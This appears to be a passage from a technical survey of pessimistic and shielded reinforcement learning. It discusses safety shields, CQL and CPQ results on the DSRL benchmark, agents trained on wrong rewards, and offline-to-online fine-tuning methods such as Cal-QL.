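This filter works like a threshold shield and tests each action separately. The reversed CQL loss, however, makes the risk estimates cautious only on average over the policy's actions. Suppose the penalty weight is 0.1 and an action makes up half the records, but the policy takes it only 20 per cent of the time. If the estimates were stored in a table, the loss would change the action's estimated risk by 0.1 × (0.2/0.5 − 1) = −0.06. An action with a true risk of 8 per cent would then have an estimate of 2 per cent, so the filter could allow it when a correct estimate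 would exclude it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also bound the failure probability after each policy update. One term in the bound is sqrt(2d) γc/(1 − γ)², where d limits how far the policy may move in one update and c is the largest expected change in failure risk in any state. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this term alone exceeds 1 unless c is below about 0.0007. The bound is lower when the network overestimates failure risk, but the size of the overestimate is unknown in practice.

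In experiments in five simulated robot domains, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with competitive task performance. It can't avoid all failures, because the agent learns which states are dangerous only from its own failures.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work entirely from a fixed dataset. Their method, CPQ, limits the expected total cost to l:

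1. Flag. Train a model of the recorded actions, and flag actions from the current policy that look unusual under this model.
2. Raise the cost. Push the estimated cost of flagged actions above l, aiming for 1.5 times l.
3. Block. Count any action with an estimated cost above l as worth zero, both when estimating values and when improving the policy.

CPQ thus applies a support-only penalty to cost instead of reward, and line 3 turns this penalty into a block. Xu and colleagues avoid raising the cost of every action the policy favours, because this would also penalize well-recorded actions. They assume rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a blocked action's value of zero could be higher than the value of every allowed action.

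Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each dataset had two million records, half from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ met the limit and earned more reward than two methods that combined an offline learner with a Lagrangian cost penalty. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit, which they attribute to the model mistakenly flagging recorded actions. The agent may therefore have earned less reward than it could have within the limit.

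### Limits met at the expense of reward

A broader test gave less favourable results. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a benchmark with 38 tasks and more than 75,000 recorded runs. The tasks come from two robot simulators, SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, and a driving simulator, MetaDrive. A normalized reward of 0 is the lowest recorded return for the task, and 1 is the highest. Normalized cost is cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

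The table gives average reward and cost for five methods. CDT, the constrained decision transformer, is a sequence model that predicts actions for a requested return and cost. BCQ-Lag combines an offline learner with a Lagrangian cost penalty.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium, reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym, reward / cost | MetaDrive, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
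| Cloning safe runs only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |

In MetaDrive, CPQ used only 6 per cent of the permitted cost and earned less reward than the worst recorded run. Across the 38 tasks, CPQ met the average limit on 20, but on 14 of those its normalized reward was 0.04 or lower. Missing data can't explain these low rewards, because on each of the 14 tasks either CDT or cloning the safe runs met the limit and earned more from the same dataset. In one Walker2d task, for example, CPQ had a reward of 0.04 and a cost of 0.21, while cloning the safe runs gave a reward of 0.79 and a cost of 0.04.

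CPQ also failed in the opposite direction, with a cost 12.5 times the limit in one task where a simulated car must press buttons. Liu and colleagues explain both failures by errors in the cost estimates. A small error in estimated reward rarely matters much, but a cost estimate has to be on the correct side of a fixed limit. The agent takes risks if the estimate is too low and avoids useful actions if it is too high. Threshold shields have the same problem when an action has little slack.

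The benchmark's definition of safety is also lenient, because it averages the normalized cost over three limits (20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium). A policy that always has a cost of 34 has an average normalized cost just under 1, so it counts as safe even though it violates the limit of 20.

Liu and colleagues also changed the datasets. With fewer runs, most methods had higher costs, and CPQ was among the most sensitive. Removing high-reward runs from the low-cost half of the data usually led to riskier policies in BulletSafetyGym, while removing them from the high-cost half tended to make policies safer. These tests vary the coverage of total rewards and costs but don't control the coverage of individual state-action pairs.

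*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use DSRL's 38 tasks. Hu and colleagues train a sequence model with an added penalty that favours high estimated reward and low estimated cost, and report that the model consistently outperforms strong earlier methods. The sequence model in the 2023 results also had the best balance of reward and cost.

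### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

A pessimistic agent can behave safely without being told what to avoid. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The methods they trained included ATAC, an offline learner with provable pessimism. The table compares its scores with those of behaviour cloning. "Medium-replay" data comes from many different policies, and "medium-expert" data comes from one mediocre policy and one expert policy.

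| Dataset | Cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper is a one-legged robot that is meant to move forward without falling. In the medium dataset, its runs last 457 steps on average. After training on negated rewards, which penalize staying upright and moving forward, it stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps.

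Li and colleagues describe a survival instinct in offline reinforcement learning, which they explain by pessimism and the way the data was collected. The simulator stops a run when the robot falls, so the data contains nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic learner gives very low values to actions that lead out of the data, so it chooses behaviour it can continue within the data. In the medium Hopper data, longer runs also have higher true returns, so an agent that stays within the data scores well.

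The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the wrong rewards. If every step upright has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, staying upright forever has a value of −100. The implementation of ATAC allows value estimates as low as −200, so leaving the data can still look worse than staying upright.

In the two-speed machine example, a pessimistic learner's behavior depends on what the log covers. Suppose all rewards are zero and the log stops whenever the machine breaks. Running fast can then lead to a state with no records, so the learner runs the machine slowly. If the log also covers many hours with the machine broken, the learner values the broken state at zero, like any other state, and has no reason to avoid it.

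Before training agents on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker2d falls. The agents received no safety labels, but their data no longer included the unsafe event. When ATAC trained on true rewards, this edit made little difference on most datasets, but it severely hurt CQL's performance. On the medium Walker2d data with true rewards, removing the falls reduced CQL's score from 81.4 to 2.1. With zero rewards the score was 2.0, so the wrong rewards were not the main cause of that failure. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without the signal that a run had ended.

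In their theorem, strong pessimism acts as a constraint. Each state-action pair outside the data has a cost of 1, and the agent maximizes the rewards it was given while keeping this cost close to zero. A strong enough penalty therefore acts much like a shield that blocks everything outside the data. The resulting policy has a high true return if the same is true of every policy that stays within the data and is best for one of the wrong rewards. It is safe if the data covers only safe states and some policy can remain within them.

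These conditions don't always hold. All HalfCheetah runs have the same length, so staying within the data doesn't favour good runs. Wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data by about half. The Hopper medium-replay data contains many ways to keep going, and the agent needs true rewards to choose among them. Broader data coverage can therefore make safe behaviour depend more on correct rewards, even though it lets a learner achieve more with them.

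A safe result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a method's safety mechanism. Li and colleagues recommend also training with wrong rewards, to measure how much of the score comes from the data and pessimism alone. They also ran ATAC and PSPI on 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets after deleting every transition with a cost. ATAC met the average limit on nine datasets, PSPI on six, and the best specialized safety method for each dataset on seven. Neither ATAC nor PSPI estimated costs, but deleting the unsafe transitions still required cost labels.

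CQL penalizes actions only in recorded states, but its policy may later reach states missing from the data. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) presents PessORL, which also lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar states. The paper proves that PessORL's estimates are below the true values and are lower in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. In the paper's benchmark tests, PessORL outperformed methods that handle only unfamiliar actions. Like other penalties, PessORL's can't distinguish dangerous unfamiliar states from harmless ones.

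### Excess pessimism or missing data

An agent may score poorly on a benchmark because its penalty excluded good behaviour or because the dataset never contained that behaviour. Comparing methods on the same data can sometimes eliminate the second explanation. On the random-behaviour dataset for HalfCheetah, PSPI scored 2.6 and ATAC 2.2, while CQL with its weakest penalty scored 30.7, so the data could support a much better policy than PSPI or ATAC found.

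Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 110 recorded runs per task. When the arm had to reach a target, PSPI succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, cloning in 59 per cent and CQL in 17 per cent. CQL did best on this task with a penalty weight of 100, the largest tested, so a weaker penalty would probably not have helped. Besides excess pessimism, unstable training could also explain CQL's low success rate.

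If every method fails, comparing them can't rule out missing data as the cause. In one SafetyGymnasium task where a car drives in circles, every method in the 2023 DSRL tests had a safety cost at least 2.5 times the limit, and cloning only the safe runs gave 3.4 times the limit. Several of the same methods met the limits in BulletSafetyGym's circle tasks, which have almost identical definitions. Liu and colleagues suggest that SafetyGymnasium's longer runs and shorter time steps may make learning harder. To test whether missing data is the cause, a researcher could record more safe driving near the states where the agents fail and retrain the agents with the same penalty.

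## Experiments in which pessimism decides what data comes next

A learner with a fixed dataset loses no information by avoiding an action missing from the log, because it can't add records of that action anyway. An agent that collects its own data gets no new records of the actions it avoids, so if it stays pessimistic after going online, it may never find out that its pessimism was wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learners therefore usually raise the estimated values of poorly known actions, so that the agent tries them and learns from the results.

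### One blocked action over two rounds

In the earlier choice between actions A and B, B's mean reward is 0.45 higher and its true failure rate is 5 per cent, half the permitted rate. The shield still blocks B because, after 100 tries, the upper bound on its risk is 18.6 per cent.

In the first round, the agent acts 1,000 times under this shield, then recomputes the shield from all the records. Every new record is of A, so the half-width of A's interval falls from 0.043 to 0.030. B still has 100 records and an upper bound of 0.186, so the shield blocks it in every later round. The agent loses 450 in expected reward per round.

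If the agent had taken B throughout the first round and B had kept failing at the same rate, the upper bound would have fallen to 0.091 and the shield would have allowed B from then on. About 638 extra tries, including about 32 failures, would have been enough.

The opposite error corrects itself. If the shield had underestimated B's risk, the agent would have taken B, and the failures would have raised the estimate.

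### A shield that learns along with the agent

Brorholt and colleagues tested how shields behave when they are computed from the agent's own data. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It uses Q-learning under a pessimistic shield, and the program recomputes the shield from all the records every 1,000 episodes. Each episode begins in the same state, so the agent can't jump to a state where it needs more data.

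By default, the shield allows an action if its worst-case risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. If no action in a state passes, a fallback rule allows the safest one and any others within 1 percentage point of it. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent ignores the shield and picks at random from all actions. The default intervals need less data than Hoeffding's but carry no statistical guarantee.

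| Environment | States | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator without slipping towards it |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a risky one with higher rewards |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it |

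Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. They compared the learned shields with no shield and with a shield built from the true probabilities. In most environments, the default shield led to about as many safety violations during training as the true-model shield. The largest loss of reward was in the gravity environment. The table shows the final policies in that environment, with the risk computed exactly from the true model.

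| Shield, gravity environment | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Default pessimistic shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Pessimistic shield with Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

At a similar risk, the agent earned less than half as much with the default shield as with the true-model shield. With Hoeffding intervals the agent never crashed, but the penalties for its steps exceeded the rewards it collected.

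The self-confirming block may not explain the whole gap, because a pessimistic shield also loses reward when it simply has few records. Giving the same shield an equal number of records, spread evenly over all state-action pairs, would separate the two causes. Maps of the visited states in the antlion environment do suggest that the self-confirming block contributes. The agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths under the learned pessimistic shields, but explored more freely around its route under the true-model shield.

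Agents explored even worse when the shield used a single estimate of each probability instead of an interval. In the antlion environment, the agent with such a shield almost never left the area around its starting point. When an action has no records, this estimator gives all its possible next states equal probability. An untried action with one fatal outcome among four therefore has an estimated risk of at least 25 per cent, even if the true risk is tiny.

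The time between updates also affects how much the agent explores before the shield becomes selective. Before the first update, almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly uses the fallback rule. Since many actions look about equally unsafe, the rule probably blocks few of them. The table gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes for different update intervals.

| Episodes between updates | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
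|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 / 9.7% | 78.71 / 5.4% | −2.32 / 0.0% |
| 500 | −10.46 / 11.0% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 2.95 / 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 / 4.5% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 8.27 / 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 / 4.0% | 57.93 / 3.6% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

The gravity and antlion results fit the idea that an early shield, built from few records, keeps the agent behaving poorly, but the sinkholes results don't, since the agent earned more reward there with frequent updates. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single update interval works best everywhere.

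The shield's lookahead also affects safety and reward. In the crossroads environment, a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, which ended badly in 40.1 per cent of episodes. With 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. This loss comes from the safety rule itself and would remain even with unlimited data.

### How a cautious shield can be less safe

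In the aircraft environment, the pessimistic shields did not produce the safest policies. The default shield's final policy was unsafe in about 8 per cent of episodes, above the 5 per cent threshold for single actions. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and collects most of its data there. The route then looks safe compared with states the agent has hardly explored, so the shield keeps the agent on it even if a safer route exists.

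Suppose the familiar route has a true risk of 8 per cent and an interval from 7 to 9 per cent. Another route has a true risk of 3 per cent, but it has so few records that its interval runs from 0 to 20 per cent. Both worst cases exceed the 5 per cent limit, so the pessimistic shield uses its fallback rule and allows only the familiar route. An optimistic shield uses each route's best case, so it blocks the familiar route at 7 per cent and allows the other at 0. In this example, the agent therefore takes the safer route under the optimistic shield.

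This effect depends on the fallback rule, because a robust shield's guarantee doesn't hold in states where no action passes. In the aircraft environment, the shield used the fallback most of the time, because learning how a randomly moving plane behaves takes more data than learning where a fixed obstacle is.

### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest fix is to let the agent sometimes try blocked actions. Brorholt and colleagues compared random exploration across all actions with exploration among only the allowed ones. When limited to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In some environments that route was good enough, and the restriction made no significant difference to the reward. In the antlion and gravity environments, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

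When the agent explores at random, the shield no longer protects it. Random choice also treats an action known to be dangerous the same as one that merely lacks data. If the agent in the three-action example picks at random in 5 per cent of its steps, collecting the 638 missing tries of B would take about 38,000 steps. The agent would also try C about 638 times in those steps. If C fails half the time, about 319 of those tries would fail, most of them after the danger is obvious. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring rarely explored states and actions instead.

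Single random steps also don't take the agent far. If a better route begins with ten blocked actions, the agent must explore on ten consecutive steps, and the probability of that at this rate is about one in ten trillion.

An optimistic shield avoids this problem because it allows an untried action until the data show that its risk is too high. But the agent must have accidents before the shield blocks a dangerous action. With a threshold of 0.1, Hoeffding intervals and a true risk of 50 per cent, the shield blocks the action after about 12 tries and six failures. If the true risk is 15 per cent, this takes about 738 tries and 111 failures. Tappler and colleagues' shield also allows accidents early on, since it permits every action in the first round of training and becomes stricter as the agent's records accumulate. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues propose combining the two approaches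 by starting with an optimistic shield and gradually tightening the limit.

A violation budget is a less drastic compromise. With the budget of 0.1 from the earlier example, the agent may take B in 40 per cent of its steps from the start. After 1,000 steps, B has about 500 records and an upper bound of 0.111, so the agent may take it in 86 per cent of steps. After another 1,000 steps, the bound is below 0.1 and the restriction no longer applies. This works only if the known actions leave part of the budget unused. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test such a loop, because their samples came from a simulator.

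The agent can also infer the safety of an unvisited pair from similar pairs. Suppose the designer of a machine with many speeds knows that the breakage risk changes by at most 1 percentage point from one speed to the next. If the upper bound on the risk at speed 10 is 4 per cent and the limit is 10 per cent, every speed up to 16 is safe before the agent has tried it. The agent may then use records from speed 16 to establish that still higher speeds are safe, so the allowed set grows without the agent ever taking an action that breaks the limit.

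Gaussian processes make this kind of inference statistical. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In its common forms, similar inputs get similar outputs. Given risk measurements at some pairs, it estimates the risk at every other pair, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the measurements. A shield can allow a pair if the estimated risk plus a multiple of the uncertainty is below the limit.

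The method assumes that the machine's behavior changes smoothly with speed. If the machine starts to vibrate violently at speed 15, the inference from speed 10 is wrong, and the first evidence may be a breakdown. The method also can't cross a range of unsafe speeds. If speeds 17 to 20 are unsafe but 21 is safe, the allowed set may never grow to include 21.

For images and other complex inputs, the designer may not know which state-action pairs are similar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments* (2024) trains a neural network to place safe and unsafe pairs far apart in an internal representation. During use, a classifier compares each proposed action with the examples in this representation and corrects the action if it looks unsafe. The learned measure of similarity replaces an assumption about smoothness, but it may fail on pairs unlike any of the examples.

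### Confidence penalties that never go away

A confidence penalty leaves an action available, but the agent may still never choose it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies bandits in which the learner starts with a log and then plays T more rounds. Its worst case for LCB is a bandit where the best arm has the fewest records and all the other arms give fixed rewards. If LCB doesn't pick the best arm in the first round, it never will, because pulling another arm can only raise that arm's score.

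LCB's worst-case total loss therefore grows in proportion to T. If the least-sampled arm has 100 records, this loss is at least 0.015 per round, however long the agent plays. For UCB, the optimistic rule, the worst-case total grows like the square root of T once the run is much longer than the log. Playing 100 times as long then multiplies the worst-case loss by about 100 for LCB and about 10 for UCB.

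UCB does badly in short runs, though. If one arm has no records and only one round is left, UCB tries that arm even if the log contains a good alternative, and the result can't inform any later choice. Sentenac and colleagues also compare both rules with the logging policy, which picks each arm as often as it appears in the log. By this standard, LCB has the better guarantee in short runs after an uneven log.

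Their own algorithm, OTO, gives exploration a budget measured in reward. The benchmark is LCB's lower bound at the start, minus a small allowance. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Find the arm that UCB would pick and the arm that LCB would pick.
2. Add up how far the lower bounds of all the arms tried through UCB, including the new candidate, lie above or below the benchmark.
3. Add the allowance once for every LCB round already played and once for every round still to come.
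4. Play the UCB arm if the total is positive, and the LCB arm otherwise.

A longer run has a larger allowance, so the algorithm explores more at the start. The parameter α sets the size of the allowance, and with α = 0 the algorithm is LCB. When T is known, the guaranteed limit on the loss relative to the logging policy is (1 + α) times LCB's, up to smaller terms. The limit relative to the best arm is close to UCB's plus a term proportional to 1/α. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the experiments. These results cover decisions with a single state, where the agent can choose any action at any time.

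### Values that start too low

CQL causes a different problem when an agent moves from a dataset to online training. The agent tries new actions, but it compares their results with estimates that are far too low. Suppose the pretrained policy has a true return of 10 and an estimated return of 4. The agent then tries an action that leads to a return of 6. As new data arrives, the estimate for this action rises towards 6, and the agent switches to it because it looks better than the old policy. The agent then gets 4 less return per run until it relearns the old policy's true return.

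In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in a CQL agent learning to pick up and place an object. The agent's success rate dropped when online training began and recovered while its value estimates rose to the correct range.

Their remedy is calibration. The estimated value of the learned policy must be at least the true value V^ref(s) of a reference policy in every recorded state s. The reference is usually the behaviour policy, whose value the method can read from the returns in the log. CQL lowers the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions, and calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) instead lowers the average of

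max( Q(s,a), V^ref(s) ).

Once an estimate falls below the reference value, this term stops pushing it down. The rest of the loss stays the same, and the change takes one line of code.

If the behaviour policy in the example has a return of 7, the pretrained policy's estimate is now at least 7, so an action worth 6 no longer looks better. Calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference, so the agent might still switch from a policy worth 10 to an action worth 8.

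Nakamoto and colleagues also bound the total loss during online training. They split each round's loss into two parts. The first is the best policy's value minus the highest estimated value, which calibration limits. The second is that estimate minus the current policy's true value, which pessimism limits. Over K rounds, one version of the bound is K times the reference policy's shortfall from the best policy, plus a term that grows like the square root of K. If the reference policy is 0.01 worse than the best policy, the shortfall contributes 10 over 1,000 rounds. If the reference policy is poor, another version applies, which depends on how well the data covers the best policy.

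On 11 simulated tasks, CQL's average score rose from 42 before online training to 71 after it, while Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. The starting scores were almost equal, so Cal-QL's advantage came from the online phase. In a task where a robotic hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Switching pessimism off when online training began did not help. The average score of agents pretrained with CQL and then trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online method, fell from 42 to 29.

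The diversity of the data also mattered. In a maze task, when the dataset was recorded along a single route, CQL's estimates were much too low and its performance did not recover from the initial drop, while Cal-QL had no drop. With a diverse dataset, the two methods performed similarly.

### Fine-tuning since Cal-QL

Nakamoto and colleagues kept training on the old data alongside the new. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the old data and found that calibration was no longer enough. In a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate dropped almost to zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate recovered but barely exceeded its pretrained level.

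The cause is what they call a downward spiral. An online record often leads to a state-action pair outside the old data, and pretraining has given that pair a low value. Suppose the pair's true value is 8 but its estimate is 2. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target for the preceding pair is 1.8 instead of 7.2. Training thus spreads the underestimate to the pairs the agent has just visited. If the online method is also pessimistic, it keeps lowering the values of untried actions.

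Zhou and colleagues let the pretrained policy act unchanged for a 5,000-step warm-up, then train on the new records with SAC. The warm-up supplies data from the states the policy reaches, and the value estimates no longer keep falling. On a real robot arm that inserts a pegged block into a frame, successes rose from 13 to 20 out of 20 attempts in 18 minutes, 11 of them spent on the warm-up. Tests without the warm-up gave worse or more variable results. Continuing with Cal-QL after the warm-up was much slower than switching to SAC, so dropping pessimism did help once the agent had suitable data.

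Related work also suggests that fine-tuning depends on the accuracy of the inherited values. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) reports better fine-tuning when estimated values are closer to actual returns. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to diverging value estimates and growing errors on the old data. It treats fine-tuning as a balance between keeping what the agent has learned and letting it change.

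A more radical option is to discard the old value estimates. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrain only a policy that imitates the data. They then briefly train a new value network on the old data before the agent goes online. In one puzzle task, this raised one algorithm's final success rate from below 0.4 to about 0.7. In most tests on three other robot tasks, it performed about as well as using an inherited value network.

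Their algorithms have no explicit conservative penalty. They attribute the low inherited values to datasets full of failed and mediocre runs, so the experiment tests the harm from outdated values more than the harm from a confidence penalty. Lower estimates may also be correct, since a worse policy has a lower true value. In a small grid with known values, the new network was more accurate than the inherited one, but the experimenters had deliberately used a misleading dataset for that grid.

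*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) postpones the choice between optimism and pessimism until the online phase. Its method, HiP3, learns a model of the environment and trains a pool of policies that balance predicted return against uncertainty in different ways. Once online, a bandit algorithm chooses a policy from the pool at every step, based on the current state, and training continues on that policy. In the paper's motivating experiment, the most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the data, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. HiP3 had the highest average score in both situations, but it requires training many policies instead of one.
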